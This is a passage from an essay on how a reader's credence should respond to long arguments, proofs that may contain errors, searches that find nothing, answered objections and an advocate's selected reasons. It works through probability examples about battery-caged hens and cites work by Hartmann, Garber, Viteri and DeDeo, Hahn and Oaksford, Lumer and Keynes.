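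|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Even the fifty-step argument leaves her credence slightly above 0.3. A reader whose credence drops well below her fallback because an argument has so many steps has wrongly concluded that the claim is probably false because the argument for it probably fails.

### Filling a gap

The table compares arguments whose steps are all equally certain, but real arguments rarely differ only in length. When a writer expands a five-step argument to ten steps, she is usually stating assumptions that the short version also needed. A reader of the short version should already have allowed for the chance that they are false.

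Suppose the reader has a credence of only 0.8 in the second step, that a hen who cannot perch is frustrated. The writer now argues for it in three substeps: hens will push hard against a weighted door to reach a perch, an animal pushes that hard only for something it badly wants, and the want does not fade after months in a cage. The reader has a credence of 0.97 in each, again independently. If all three are true, so is the step, so her credence in it should now be at least 0.97³, or 0.91. It could be higher, since hens might be frustrated even if one of the substeps is false. If the argument has nine other steps at 0.95 and her fallback is 0.3, her credence that cages are wrong rises from 0.65 to 0.70, although the argument has grown from ten steps to twelve.

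Filling a gap can also expose overconfidence. If she had given the substeps 0.9 each, they would all be true with probability 0.73. She need not lower her credence in the step, because she may have other grounds for it. But if she looks for other grounds and finds none, her original 0.8 was too high, and the shorter argument looked better only because it left out the doubtful substeps.

Support for a step that the reader already accepts doesn't raise her credence in the conclusion. In *Confirmation, Coherence and the Strength of Arguments*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) see this as a problem for measuring an argument's strength by how much it raises credence. In their example, someone argues that it will rain today because the air will rise, cool and form clouds, and then adds that air pressure is falling. The longer argument seems stronger to them, but once a reader is certain about the clouds,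 learning about the pressure doesn't change her credence in rain. Hartmann and Trpin propose measuring strength by coherence instead, meaning how well the premises and the conclusion fit together.

The fault mostly disappears if the reader is unsure about the clouds. In one of their numerical examples, rain has a probability of 0.6 if the clouds form and 0.4 if they do not, and the clouds have a probability of 0.7 if the pressure is falling and 0.3 if it is not. A reader who gives falling pressure a probability of 0.5 has a credence of 0.50 in rain, and learning that the pressure is falling raises it to 0.54. Most premises in moral and political arguments are uncertain, so an argument that supports its premises can easily be stronger than one that merely states them.

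On one version of Hartmann and Trpin's measure, adding an irrelevant premise weakens a good argument. "It rained earlier, so the street is wet" becomes weaker if the speaker adds that there are no people on Mars. They suggest that the extra premise distracts from the good one, and they ask for more work on whether the argument should count as weaker. That result seems wrong as a guide to credence, because the remark about Mars doesn't change how likely the street is to be wet. It is easy to make the same mistake when multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps. The calculation should include only the sentences that the conclusion needs, and a long essay usually contains many others.

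### A second route

A writer can also strengthen an argument of ten doubtful steps by adding a second route to the same conclusion. Suppose the second route also has ten steps at 0.95 and succeeds or fails independently of the first. Each route fails with probability 0.40, so both fail with probability 0.16. With the fallback of 0.3, the reader's credence should rise from 0.72 to 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.89. The argument now has twenty steps, like the weak chain in the table, but a single chain of twenty steps would fail with probability 0.64, four times the probability that both routes fail.

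The gain shrinks if the routes share premises, just as overlapping reports are weaker evidence than independent ones. If the two routes share five of their ten steps, the reader's confidence should rise only to 0.81. A writer with a good second route can therefore support her conclusion better by keeping that route separate than by adding it to the end of the first.

### Detail in the claim and detail in the support

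Under the conjunction rule, adding to a claim can never make it more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this rule famous in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. They were wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

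"Battery cages are wrong" makes one claim. "Battery cages are wrong because they weaken hens' bones, and the government should ban them within five years" makes three. If a reader has a credence of 0.7 that the cages are wrong, 0.8 that weak bones are the reason if they are wrong, and 0.5 that a five-year ban is right if both are true, her credence in the whole is 0.28. The longer version may sound better informed, but it is easier to refute because showing that any one of its claims is false is enough.

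Verheij shows that adding to an argument's premises can raise the probability of its conclusion, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose a reader knows that a cage has no perch, and her credence that hens strongly want to perch is 0.5. She thinks the probability that the hens in the cage suffer is 0.95 if hens do want to perch and 0.45 if they don't, so her credence that they suffer is 0.70. A description of the door-pushing experiments then raises her credence that hens strongly want to perch to 0.9, which raises her credence that these hens suffer to 0.90. If the writer had added that this breed has lost the urge to perch, her credence that they suffer would have fallen.

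The same sentence can be evidence for a conclusion or part of the conclusion itself. If a writer offers "cages weaken hens' bones" as evidence that cages are wrong, a reader who doubts it can still rely on the other evidence, but if the writer makes it part of the conclusion, any doubt about it is also a doubt about the conclusion. Long arguments often drift from one use to the other, so it helps to check what the writer set out to prove.

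### What can a proof teach an ideal reasoner?

Purely deductive arguments create a puzzle for the theory. The axioms of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, and they require a conclusion to be at least as probable as the conjunction of any premises that imply it. Someone whose credences obey the axioms has therefore already taken every logical consequence into account, which philosophers call logical omniscience. For such a person, a proof of any length would have a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as a repetition, and would not change her credence in the conclusion.

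Pollock used Fermat's last theorem to argue against probabilism, the view that degrees of justification obey the axioms of probability. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Fermat claimed it in the seventeenth century, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The theorem is a necessary truth, so its probability has always been 1. If degrees of justification were probabilities, people would therefore have been fully justified in believing it before anyone had a proof. Pollock thought this was plainly false and concluded that probabilism was untenable.

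Verheij replies by distinguishing ideal from actual justification. The theorem was always ideally justified, but it was not actually justified until Wiles proved it. This distinction preserves the axioms as a description of perfect reasoning, but it doesn't help a mathematician in 1990 decide how confident to be in the theorem, or any reader decide how much a chain of deductions should change her confidence.

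Other replies allow for imperfect reasoners. The statistician I. J. Good argued that probabilities can change through thinking alone. For example, a chess player's credence that she has a winning position goes up and down as she calculates, although she sees nothing new on the board. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), suggested that a possibility is open for a person if she does not know it to be false, and that she need not know everything that follows from what she knows. On this view, a mathematician in 1990 could reasonably have had a credence of 0.9 in Fermat's Last Theorem, which had not yet been proved.

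The obvious objection is that she can be led into a bet she is certain to lose. If she sells a ticket for $9 that pays $10 if the theorem is true, she will lose a dollar. But she could only have found that out by proving the theorem, and anyone who wanted to exploit her would have had to prove it too. She was no more careless than someone who bets on a finished race before the result is announced. The argument from bets still has force against incoherence that she could easily have noticed.

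Daniel Garber's 1983 paper, *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, addresses how an old observation can support a new theory. When Einstein's theory of gravity explained why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, astronomers had known about the shift for decades. The observation seemed to support Einstein's theory, but nobody could update on it, because everybody already had a credence of 1 in it. Garber's answer is that scientists learned something new, that the theory implies the observation. He treats this implication as a proposition in its own right, which a scientist can be uncertain about until she sees the derivation.

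The same method assigns a likelihood ratio to a deductive argument. Let A be the principle that it is wrong to pay people to make animals suffer severely for a trivial benefit, and let C be the claim that it is wrong to buy eggs from caged hens. A reader has a credence of 0.8 in A. She has never connected the two claims, and her credence in C is 0.5 if A is true and 0.2 if A is false, so 0.44 overall. Someone then shows her that A implies C, given facts about cages that she already accepts. If her credence in A stays the same, her credence in C should rise to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. Her odds on C rise from 0.79 to 5.25, so the argument has a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 for her. For a reader who had already seen the connection, the ratio would be 1.

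Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no version of Garber's approach can solve the problem of old evidence, and that a standard Bayesian solution is available. Later work extended the approach to theories that make an observation probable without strictly implying it, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated. These objections concern whether old observations support new theories, so they count less against the simpler idea that a reader learns something by following a derivation.

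### Arguments as constraints on belief

Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, offer another way to represent what the reader of the egg argument learned. They treat argumentation as a form of learning. Someone who accepts "if A then C" adopts the constraint that her new credence in C given A must be 1. She then picks new credences that satisfy the constraint and are otherwise as close as possible to her old ones. Eva and Hartmann measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each possibility's new credence by the logarithm of the ratio of new credence to old, then adds up the results. It is zero when nothing has changed.

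They developed this method for learning premises, not as an answer to logical omniscience, but it applies directly to the egg argument. If the reader's credence in A has to remain at 0.8, the method gives 0.84 for C, as before. If her credence in A can change, the closest credences that satisfy the constraint are 0.67 for A and 0.73 for C. She becomes more confident that buying the eggs is wrong, but less confident in the principle, because she has learned that it has a consequence she doubted. Neither reaction is irrational. A valid argument shows that she cannot consistently accept the premises and reject the conclusion, but which of them she should revise depends on her other beliefs.

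An example about gold shows why Eva and Hartmann do not treat "if A then C" as just another statement to update on. A reader knows that there is gold in exactly one of four regions, the south-west, south-east, north-west or north-east, and gives each a credence of 0.25. Someone tells her that if the gold is in the west, there is a 50% chance that it is in the south-west. She already believed this, so her credences should not change. But logicians often read "if west, then south-west" as "either not west or south-west", which rules out only the north-west. Her credence in that statement is already 0.75, and lowering it to 0.5 would double her credence in the north-west. If she instead treats what she was told as a constraint on her credence in south-west given west, which is already 0.5, her beliefs stay the same.

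Eva and Hartmann also ask why validity matters when the premises are uncertain. They consider a reader who becomes certain of "if A then C" and more confident in A, but not certain of it. Her credence in C must then rise. If she instead becomes more confident in C and infers A, which is an invalid pattern, her credence in A could rise or fall.

But the guarantee depends on her being certain of the conditional. Suppose a campaigner argues that farms in a certain chain have healthy hens, that the local farm belongs to the chain, and that its hens are therefore healthy. The reader started with a credence of 0.1 that the farm belongs to the chain. She thought that a farm's hens are healthy with probability 0.2 if it belongs to the chain and 0.8 if it does not, so her credence that the local hens are healthy was 0.74. The campaigner proves that the farm belongs to the chain and persuades her to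 raise the 0.2 to 0.5. Her credence that the local hens are healthy falls to 0.5, even though the argument is valid and she has become more confident in both premises.

### Proofs that may contain mistakes

Real reasoners miss consequences and also make mistakes in deriving them. David Hume pointed out that the chance of error in a chain of reasoning grows with every step. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) calculate in *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* that if each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Many proofs are longer than that, especially when every step is written out. By this reasoning, mathematicians should have less confidence in their theorems than in everyday beliefs.

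Wolpert and Kinney (2020), in *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, model the community of mathematicians as a computer that sometimes makes random errors. The computer repeatedly adds questions to a list of open questions, tries to answer them, and moves those it has answered to a list of accepted answers, from which it can later withdraw them. If it ran forever, it would settle on each possible answer with some probability. For simplicity, Wolpert and Kinney make the generous assumption that the credences of today's mathematicians match these long-run probabilities.

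In this model, a set of claims is a proof path to a theorem if the community is at least as likely to accept those claims when it accepts the theorem as when it does not, given the proof paths it already has. By the chain rule for likelihood ratios, each new path multiplies the odds on the theorem by the first probability divided by the second. Every further path with a ratio above 1 must therefore raise credence in the theorem, even though any of the paths may contain a mistake. (Wolpert and Kinney also equate this ratio with the odds on the theorem before the new path, which is a slip, but the result does not depend on it.)

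The model also suggests that the earlier figure of 0.89 for two ten-step routes was too low. Suppose the fallback of 0.3 is the reader's credence before she sees any argument, because a flawed argument for a claim is equally likely to turn up whether the claim is true or false. The first route raised her credence from 0.3 to 0.72, a likelihood ratio of about 6. If the second route has the same ratio given the first, her credence should rise to 0.94. The earlier figure is lower because its calculation assumed that the two routes succeed or fail independently. But a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion, so anything that makes the conclusion more credible, including another route to it, also makes this route more likely to be sound.

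A conclusion can support the steps that lead to it. Philosophers call this abduction. Wolpert and Kinney prove a simple version, in which if one statement would make a second more probable, then establishing the second makes the first more probable. Mathematicians often reason this way. Viteri and DeDeo mention the famously laborious proof that 1 + 1 = 2, which makes nobody more confident in the sum but gives some reassurance about the axioms.

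Viteri and DeDeo's own model applies these ideas to whole proofs. Each claim is a point in a network, linked to the claims it depends on and the claims that depend on it. A simulated reader starts with a mild bias towards believing each claim and goes through the network repeatedly. Each time she visits a claim, she usually counts it as true or false in line with the majority of its neighbours in both directions. How often she goes against them depends on how reliable she takes the links to be. Her credence in a claim is the share of the time that she counts it as true.

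The first version of the paper, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020), reports results for forty-eight proofs from Coq, a program for writing proofs that a computer can check, and for four human works: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius on conic sections, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Wiles's proof of Fermat's theorem. If each link has a one in a hundred chance of error, a simple chain is more likely to fail than not once it reaches 69 steps. But the simulated reader reached a credence above 0.999 in Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, whose network has 28,984 claims. In most cases, she ended up more confident in the theorem than in any single link.

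Confidence fades along each path from one claim to another, but in a dense network the number of paths can grow as fast as confidence fades. Once the error rate falls below a certain level, belief spreads through the whole network. This can't happen in a chain, where there is only one path. Belief also fails to spread this way when the reader relies too heavily on either direction of support. If she relies almost entirely on her sense that the theorem is right, for example, her doubts about it spread down through the proof and good axioms cannot correct them.

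Wiles's proof and Spinoza's *Ethics* did less well, at 0.94 and 0.91. Viteri and DeDeo partly attribute the result for Wiles to the way texts written for people leave out a common lemma on some of the occasions they use it, so the network drawn from the proof has fewer links. The *Ethics* was the only non-mathematical work. A four-hundred-word argument about hens would have perhaps a dozen claims with few links between them, which makes it much closer to a chain than to Gödel's theorem. Its reader should expect little help from this effect.

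Viteri and DeDeo stress that they describe how people come to believe proofs, not how confident people ought to be. A theorem with a flawed proof could inspire the same certainty, and they had no collection of failed proofs to compare. Their model also assumes that a false premise makes its consequences look false, although in logic a false premise leaves the conclusion open. This assumption makes it easy for a network to end up entirely believed or entirely disbelieved. The high figures may therefore reflect the assumption and the reader's initial bias as well as the proofs.

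They nevertheless find that a long argument is more trustworthy when its claims support one another along several paths. In *Reliability of mathematical inference*, Avigad (2019) addresses the same problem in mathematics. He asks how ordinary proofs can reliably meet the standard of formal correctness when full formal derivations are so long and fragile, and describes habits of mathematicians that make this possible.

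Some proofs are too long for any of this to help. In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) notes that basic results in the theory of computation suggest that many theorems have only proofs that are exponentially longer than their statements. He argues that such proofs cannot serve as good reasons for the theorems they establish. If a computer checked one, a mathematician could still become very confident in the theorem, but her confidence would depend on how much she trusted the computer and its programmers.

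## What does a thorough search, or an answered objection, add?

A mathematician who checks a proof and finds no mistake has more reason to trust it, although the proof is the same length. A writer can offer the same kind of support by reporting a search. "I looked for studies showing that hens don't care about perches, and found none" adds no new fact about hens, but it can raise a reader's credence as much as a new reason would. The size of the increase depends on how thorough the search was, meaning how likely it was to find a flaw or counter-reason if there was one.

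### Finding nothing

Let C be the claim that hens badly want to perch. Suppose that if C is false, some study shows as much, and the writer's search finds that study with probability d. If C is true, no such study exists, and the search never turns one up by mistake. The search is then certain to come back empty if C is true, and does so with probability 1 − d if C is false. The likelihood ratio of an empty search is therefore

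1 / (1 − d)

A careless search, with d = 0.2, has a ratio of 1.25 and raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.56. A careful one, with d = 0.9, has a ratio of 10 and raises it to 0.91. In log-odds the careful search is worth 2.30, nearly as much as four independent reasons of the kind that is right 65% of the time. If nobody searched, d is zero and the ratio is 1. (All this assumes that the writer would have mentioned a contrary study if she had found one, which an advocate might not.)

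Searches also raise false alarms, since a badly run study can suggest that hens don't care about perches when they do. If f is the probability that the search reports a contrary study although C is true, the ratio becomes (1 − f)/(1 − d). Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence*, use an equivalent formula from medical testing, where d is the sensitivity of a test and 1 − f its selectivity. For a reader who starts at 0.5:

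| Thoroughness d | Credence if nothing found, f = 0 | Credence if nothing found, f = 0.2 | Credence if a flaw is reported, f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

False alarms make little difference when a careful search finds no flaw, but they matter much more when it reports one, because a reported flaw would reduce credence to zero if false alarms never happened. In the top row, the search is as likely to report a flaw in a true claim as in a false one, so neither result should change credence.

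Hahn and colleagues also work out when a positive finding is more convincing than a negative one. For a reader who starts at 0.5, this happens when selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1, which they say is common in clinical and psychological tests. Suppose a test detects 60% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of safe ones. A toxic result has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.05 = 12 and raises the credence that the drug is toxic to 0.92. A clean result has a ratio of 0.95/0.40 = 2.4 and raises the credence that it is safe to only 0.70. If the two percentages were swapped, the clean result would be more convincing. The comparison also depends on the prior, because it concerns final credences. If only one drug in ten is toxic, the ratios stay the same, but a toxic result leaves the reader with a credence of 0.57 that the drug is toxic, while a clean result leaves her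 with a credence of 0.96 that it is safe.

Failing to find evidence for a claim is evidence against it if you actually searched, were not already certain whether the claim was true, and were looking for something more probable if it is true than if it is false. Stephens (2011) shows this in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, which examines the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, as used by Donald Rumsfeld about weapons in Iraq and Carl Sagan about intelligent life on other planets. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is evidence that no bear has come by. But if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying there, the snow would look the same either way, so the lack of tracks is not evidence that no bear came.

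Stephens thinks the motto owes part of its appeal to statistics, where a trial that finds no difference between a drug and a placebo may simply have been poorly designed. The search formula also covers this case, with d as the trial's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. At the usual false-alarm rate of 5%, finding no difference in a trial with a power of 0.8 gives a ratio of 4.75 in favour of there being none. With a power of 0.2, the ratio is only 1.2.

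### Letting the reader see the search

A reader seldom knows how thorough a writer was. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the search for contrary studies was careless (d = 0.2) or careful (d = 0.9). If hens don't want to perch, the search would have come back empty with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so the bare report "I found none" has a likelihood ratio of 2.2 and raises her credence that they do from 0.5 to 0.69. The writer then adds a paragraph on the databases, the search terms and the handling of borderline studies, which raises her probability that the search was careful to 0.9. Her credence that hens want to perch should now be 0.85. The added paragraph contains nothing about hens, so a reader who counted only reasons would dismiss it as padding.

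A longer argument can also help the reader search for errors herself. In the last section's example, the ten steps of an argument had a 0.60 probability of all being true, and a reader with a fallback of 0.3 had a credence of 0.72. In a compressed version, she might notice a false step only 30% of the time. If she looks for one and finds none, her credence should rise to 0.78. In a version that spells out every step, she might notice a false one 80% of the time, so finding none should raise her credence to 0.92. The fuller argument deserves more credence because she had a better chance of finding a false step in it and found none. But she has to do the checking. If she skims the long version, she may be less likely to notice a false step than she would have been in the short one.

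### Searching the same place twice

If two searches miss things independently, the chance that both miss a flaw is (1 − d)², and their likelihood ratios multiply. Searches that look in the same place usually miss the same things. Suppose that if hens don't want to perch, the study showing this is equally likely to be in a scientific journal or in an egg producer's internal report. A journal search finds a published study 80% of the time and never finds an internal report, so overall d is 0.4, and an empty search raises a reader's credence that hens want to perch from 0.5 to 0.63.

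If someone else repeats the journal search and also finds nothing, the chance that both would miss a contrary study is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 = 0.52, and the reader's credence rises only to 0.66. However many people repeat the search, her credence can't pass 0.67, because a contrary study has a 50% chance of being outside the journals. If the second person instead searches the producers' reports, again with an 80% chance of finding a study that is there, and finds nothing, the chance that both searches would miss a contrary study falls to 0.2 and the reader's credence rises to 0.83.

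The second search therefore has a ratio of 3 if it looks somewhere new and 1.15 if it doesn't. The ratio for a new place is higher than the first search's 1.67 because finding nothing in the journals made it more likely that any contrary study is in the reports. A writer who says she checked her case three times tells the reader little unless she also says whether she checked it differently each time.

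### Arguments from ignorance in the laboratory

Arguments from ignorance, like the one about the safe drug, rest on a search that found nothing, so psychologists have used them to test whether people consider how thorough the search was. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, gave people short dialogues in which one speaker tries to convince another. They varied whether the evidence was positive or negative, how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion, and whether the evidence came from one test or fifty. All three had the effect the theory predicts.

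The experiment used only two topics, and Hahn and colleagues thought the contrast between one test and fifty was almost impossible to ignore. In their follow-up, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read dialogues on four topics, including the privatisation of public transport and the dangers of cloning. The researchers varied the source, for example a research body or a street interview with passers-by, instead of the number of tests. For every version, each participant rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be.

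| What varied | Mean rating, stronger version | Mean rating, weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Source reliable or unreliable | 5.58 | 3.21 |
| Evidence positive or negative | 4.53 | 4.27 |
| Listener "fairly convinced" or "sort of believed" | 4.47 | 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but only the first was large. The ratings are also hard to interpret as credences. Someone who was fairly convinced and then heard a further argument on the same side should end up well above the middle of the scale, yet the mean was below 5. Participants may have been rating the argument itself, or their own opinion of the claim.

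Hahn and Oaksford later fitted a Bayesian model to these ratings, and *Rational argument, rational inference* presents the fit as showing that the pattern is compatible with the theory. This is a modest result, because they chose the probabilities that best matched the ratings. The experiment on arguments that mention Hitler was a harder test, because the participants' own estimates fixed the prediction in advance.

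A second experiment by Hahn and colleagues came closer to varying d itself. Their starting example is a staff picnic whose organiser reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is strong evidence that he is coming if everyone else has replied, and no evidence if nobody has. If a share r of the staff have replied, and people are equally likely to reply whether or not they plan to come, the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − r), the same as for an empty search. Philosophers call a source epistemically closed when anything it omits can be taken as false. A railway timetable is nearly closed with respect to stops, so if it doesn't list Hatfield, the train doesn't stop there.

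In this experiment, 72 undergraduates rated inferences from a library catalogue, a timetable, a set of medical notes and a newspaper archive. Evidence from silence was always weaker than a direct positive statement, but how much weaker depended on the source. The inference from the lack of a denial to the truth of a claim, which has the same form as the ghost argument, had a mean rating of 3.36, well above zero. For the library, the inference that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't record it as absent was rated 6.16, compared with 4.0 for the inference that it was absent because the catalogue didn't record it as on the shelf. The two inferences are too similar in form to explain the difference, which probably comes from what people know about catalogues.

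The effect of the amount of testing has proved less robust. In *An Epistemic Principle of Charity in Informal Argument Evaluation*, Madsen, Oaksford and colleagues (2024) gave 232 people six kinds of dialogue. Half the participants read weak versions and half read strong ones. In the argument from ignorance, the weak version cited one study that had found no harm from a policy, and the strong version cited fifty. The difference in ratings was only borderline significant. Argument strength was not the researchers' main interest, and they call their manipulation of it tentative. Participants who read "fifty studies" did not see the "one study" version for comparison, and most people who read an argument outside a laboratory have no such comparison either.

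If each study had a 0.2 chance of detecting harm and their misses were independent, one clean study would have a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and fifty would have a ratio of about 70,000. But fifty studies that share a blind spot may provide little more evidence than one or two, as the journal searches showed, and the dialogues included no information about whether the studies shared one. So it is not clearly a mistake to respond only a little more strongly to fifty studies than to one.

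### What an answered objection removes

An objection describes a way the claim could be false. Suppose a reader has a credence of 0.6 that battery cages are wrong. She gives 0.15 to the possibility that the alternatives are no better for the hens (because free-range birds peck one another to death), 0.15 to the possibility that hens barely suffer, and 0.10 to the possibility that their suffering doesn't count. The writer then shows that free-range flocks of calmer breeds hardly ever peck one another to death. If this fully answers the objection, the first 0.15 drops to 0 and the reader rescales the rest to add up to 1. Her credence that cages are wrong rises to 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71.

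The likelihood ratio of a complete reply is again 1/(1 − d), where d is now the share of her doubt that the objection accounted for. Here d is 0.15/0.4, or 0.375, so the ratio is 1.6. The same reply would remove all doubt for a reader who doubted the claim only because of pecking, but it would not change the credence of one who never took pecking seriously, however well the writer argues. The rescaling also raises the two surviving doubts, from 0.15 to 0.18 and from 0.10 to 0.12, so a good reply can reasonably leave a reader more worried about the objections that the writer ignored.

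Some replies answer objections the reader hadn't thought of. If the news about pecking lowers her credence from 0.6 to 0.5 and a complete reply brings it back to 0.6, the writer has used a hundred words for no net change. If the reply is poor, her credence should stay below 0.6, and the writer would have been more persuasive saying nothing. The one gain comes from the doubt a sensible reader reserves for objections she has never heard. If the writer has raised and met what specialists regard as the best objection, the reply works as part of a search, and that doubt should shrink.

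Daniel O'Keefe's *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) pooled experiments that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones. Messages that raised counterarguments and refuted them were slightly more persuasive than messages that left them out, while messages that raised counterarguments without refuting them were slightly less persuasive. The theory would predict both results, but it predicts a clear benefit only for audiences who already had the objection in mind, and the averages combine these audiences with others who did not. A refutation can also persuade by making the speaker seem fair or well informed.

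### Justification as the exclusion of errors

The philosopher Christoph Lumer (2018), in *Argumentation and Inference*, bases a theory of justification on this idea. He starts from the fact that even a good justification can lead to a false conclusion, and equates a justification's strength with how far it excludes possible errors. He lists six sources of error. The premises may be weak, or the method may not always lead to the truth. The arguer may not have examined the matter thoroughly enough. The material may be too poor to support a firm conclusion, as when a blurred scan leaves a doctor unsure of a baby's sex. The arguer may have applied a good method carelessly, or the theory behind the method may be wrong.

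Each dimension receives a value from 0 to 1, and the strength of the justification is the product of all six. If every value is 0.9, the product is 0.53. Elaboration can both strengthen and weaken a justification, because more intensive examination excludes more errors but more complex reasoning offers more opportunities for slips. Suppose longer work raises the value for examination from 0.7 to 0.9, lowers the value for correct application from 0.95 to 0.85, and leaves the other four unchanged. The product of those two values rises from 0.67 to 0.77, so the extra length strengthens the justification overall.

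Lumer intends the theory for cases where two justifications conflict and nobody can combine them into one. In one of his examples, a general practitioner says that urologist A treats almost all his patients successfully and that urologist B is poor, while a friend who leans towards alternative medicine says the reverse. The practitioner has seen a fairly random sample of patients and read the specialists' letters, while the friend relies on how satisfied a few like-minded acquaintances were. Lumer would accept the practitioner's judgment and reject the friend's. If the two justifications were equally strong, he would have people suspend belief, or give each side a probability of 0.5 if they had to act.

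He denies that strength is the same as probability, partly because two justifications can give a claim the same probability even though one rests on far more careful work. That objection succeeds against a theory based only on the final credence, but it has less force against likelihood ratios, since the intensity of the examination, d, enters their calculation directly. The product also has a drawback as a guide to belief. A hasty argument for a claim might score 0.1, but the reader shouldn't lower her credence to 0.1 for that reason, any more than she should when one long chain of steps probably fails. If the friend's report about the urologists has any value, rejecting it outright discards information that a small likelihood ratio would preserve.

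### Balance and weight

Lumer is right that a single number can fail to reflect how much work went into it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes made a related distinction between the balance of the evidence and its weight. The balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence determines the probability, while the weight is the total amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but on Keynes's account it always adds weight. He said he was unsure how important the distinction was.

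Two hypothetical observers each estimate the probability that the next hen will choose a perch over extra floor space. One has watched four hens, and two chose the perch. The other has watched 400, and 200 did. If both began by regarding every possible proportion of perch-choosing hens as equally probable, Bayes' rule gives each of them a probability of (perch-choosers + 1)/(hens + 2), which is 0.5 in both cases. Ten more hens then all choose the perch. The first observer's probability rises to 13/16, or 0.81, and the second's to 211/412, or 0.51. The second observer's 396 extra hens did not change the credence of 0.5, but they made it much less sensitive to new evidence.

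It is less obvious where such stability could come from when a claim is simply true or false. The amount an independent reason shifts the log-odds doesn't depend on how many reasons came before it. If a reader who has heard ten independent reasons on each side and a reader who has heard none are both at 0.5, a further independent reason that is right 65% of the time should move either of them to 0.65. The well-read person's credence is more stable because the next reason she meets is rarely independent of what she already knows, so it adds less for her than for a newcomer. She has also seen many objections and their answers, so a new objection surprises her less, and she can reasonably suspect that it has an answer too.

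A long, even-handed essay on battery cages can therefore help a reader without changing her credence. She may start and finish at 0.5, but the next campaign leaflet should now shift her credence less, and she has less to gain from reading more before she decides.

Correlation reduces the weight of evidence just as it reduces its strength. If the 400 hens all grew up in one shed, and their choices correlate at 0.3 as a result, then by Clemen and Winkler's formula they are worth little more than three independent hens. The second observer would then have no better reason than the first to keep their earlier view when the next ten hens, from ten other farms, all choose the perch.

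## How should credence change when the arguer chose the reasons?

An empty search is good evidence only if the writer would have mentioned whatever she found, and many writers wouldn't. Advocates, such as barristers, salespeople and campaign leaflet writers, choose which reasons to present in order to win agreement. Everything an advocate says may be true and relevant, but she includes it only because it helps her side.

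### Counting an advocate's reasons

Suppose an advocate against battery cages shows the reader every reason on her side and none on the other. The number of reasons available to her varies by luck around an average, following a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when they happen independently at a steady rate. If it is true that cages are wrong, the average is 6. If it is false, the average is 5, because false claims usually have a good deal to be said for them too. The probability that she has exactly k reasons when the average is m is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers up to k. Dividing the probability for an average of 6 by the probability for 5 gives the likelihood ratio of the count:

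(6/5)ᵏ × e⁻¹ = 0.368 × 1.2ᵏ

| Reasons shown | Likelihood ratio | Credence, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 1.58 | 0.61 |
| 12 | 3.28 | 0.77 |

Hearing only three reasons for the claim lowers the reader's credence in it, because an advocate would probably have found more if the claim were true. Each further reason still raises the likelihood ratio by a fifth, so the reader's credence should always be higher after four reasons than after three.

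One can picture a pool of about eleven considerations behind these averages, six for the truth and five against it. A favourable consideration that the reader met by chance would have a ratio of 6/5, or 1.2. Eight of them, met by chance with no unfavourable ones, would have a combined ratio of 4.30 and raise her credence to 0.81. Eight from the advocate raise it only to 0.61, because she multiplies the ratio by 0.37 to allow for the opposing considerations that the advocate left out.

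If an opponent then shows all his reasons, she no longer has to guess, so the allowance cancels and the joint ratio is 1.2 to the power of the difference between the two counts. Eight reasons against five give a ratio of 1.73 and a credence of 0.63. If he can find only two, her credence is 0.75.

The count matters only because a true claim makes more reasons available. If the average were 6 either way, the ratio would be 1 for three reasons, eight or twenty. Something like this happens in a debating society, where a good speaker can find eight things to say for whichever side the toss of a coin gives her. (The content of a particular reason may still be news to the reader. The calculation treats all reasons as equally weighty, and one fact about suffering can outweigh several about egg prices.)

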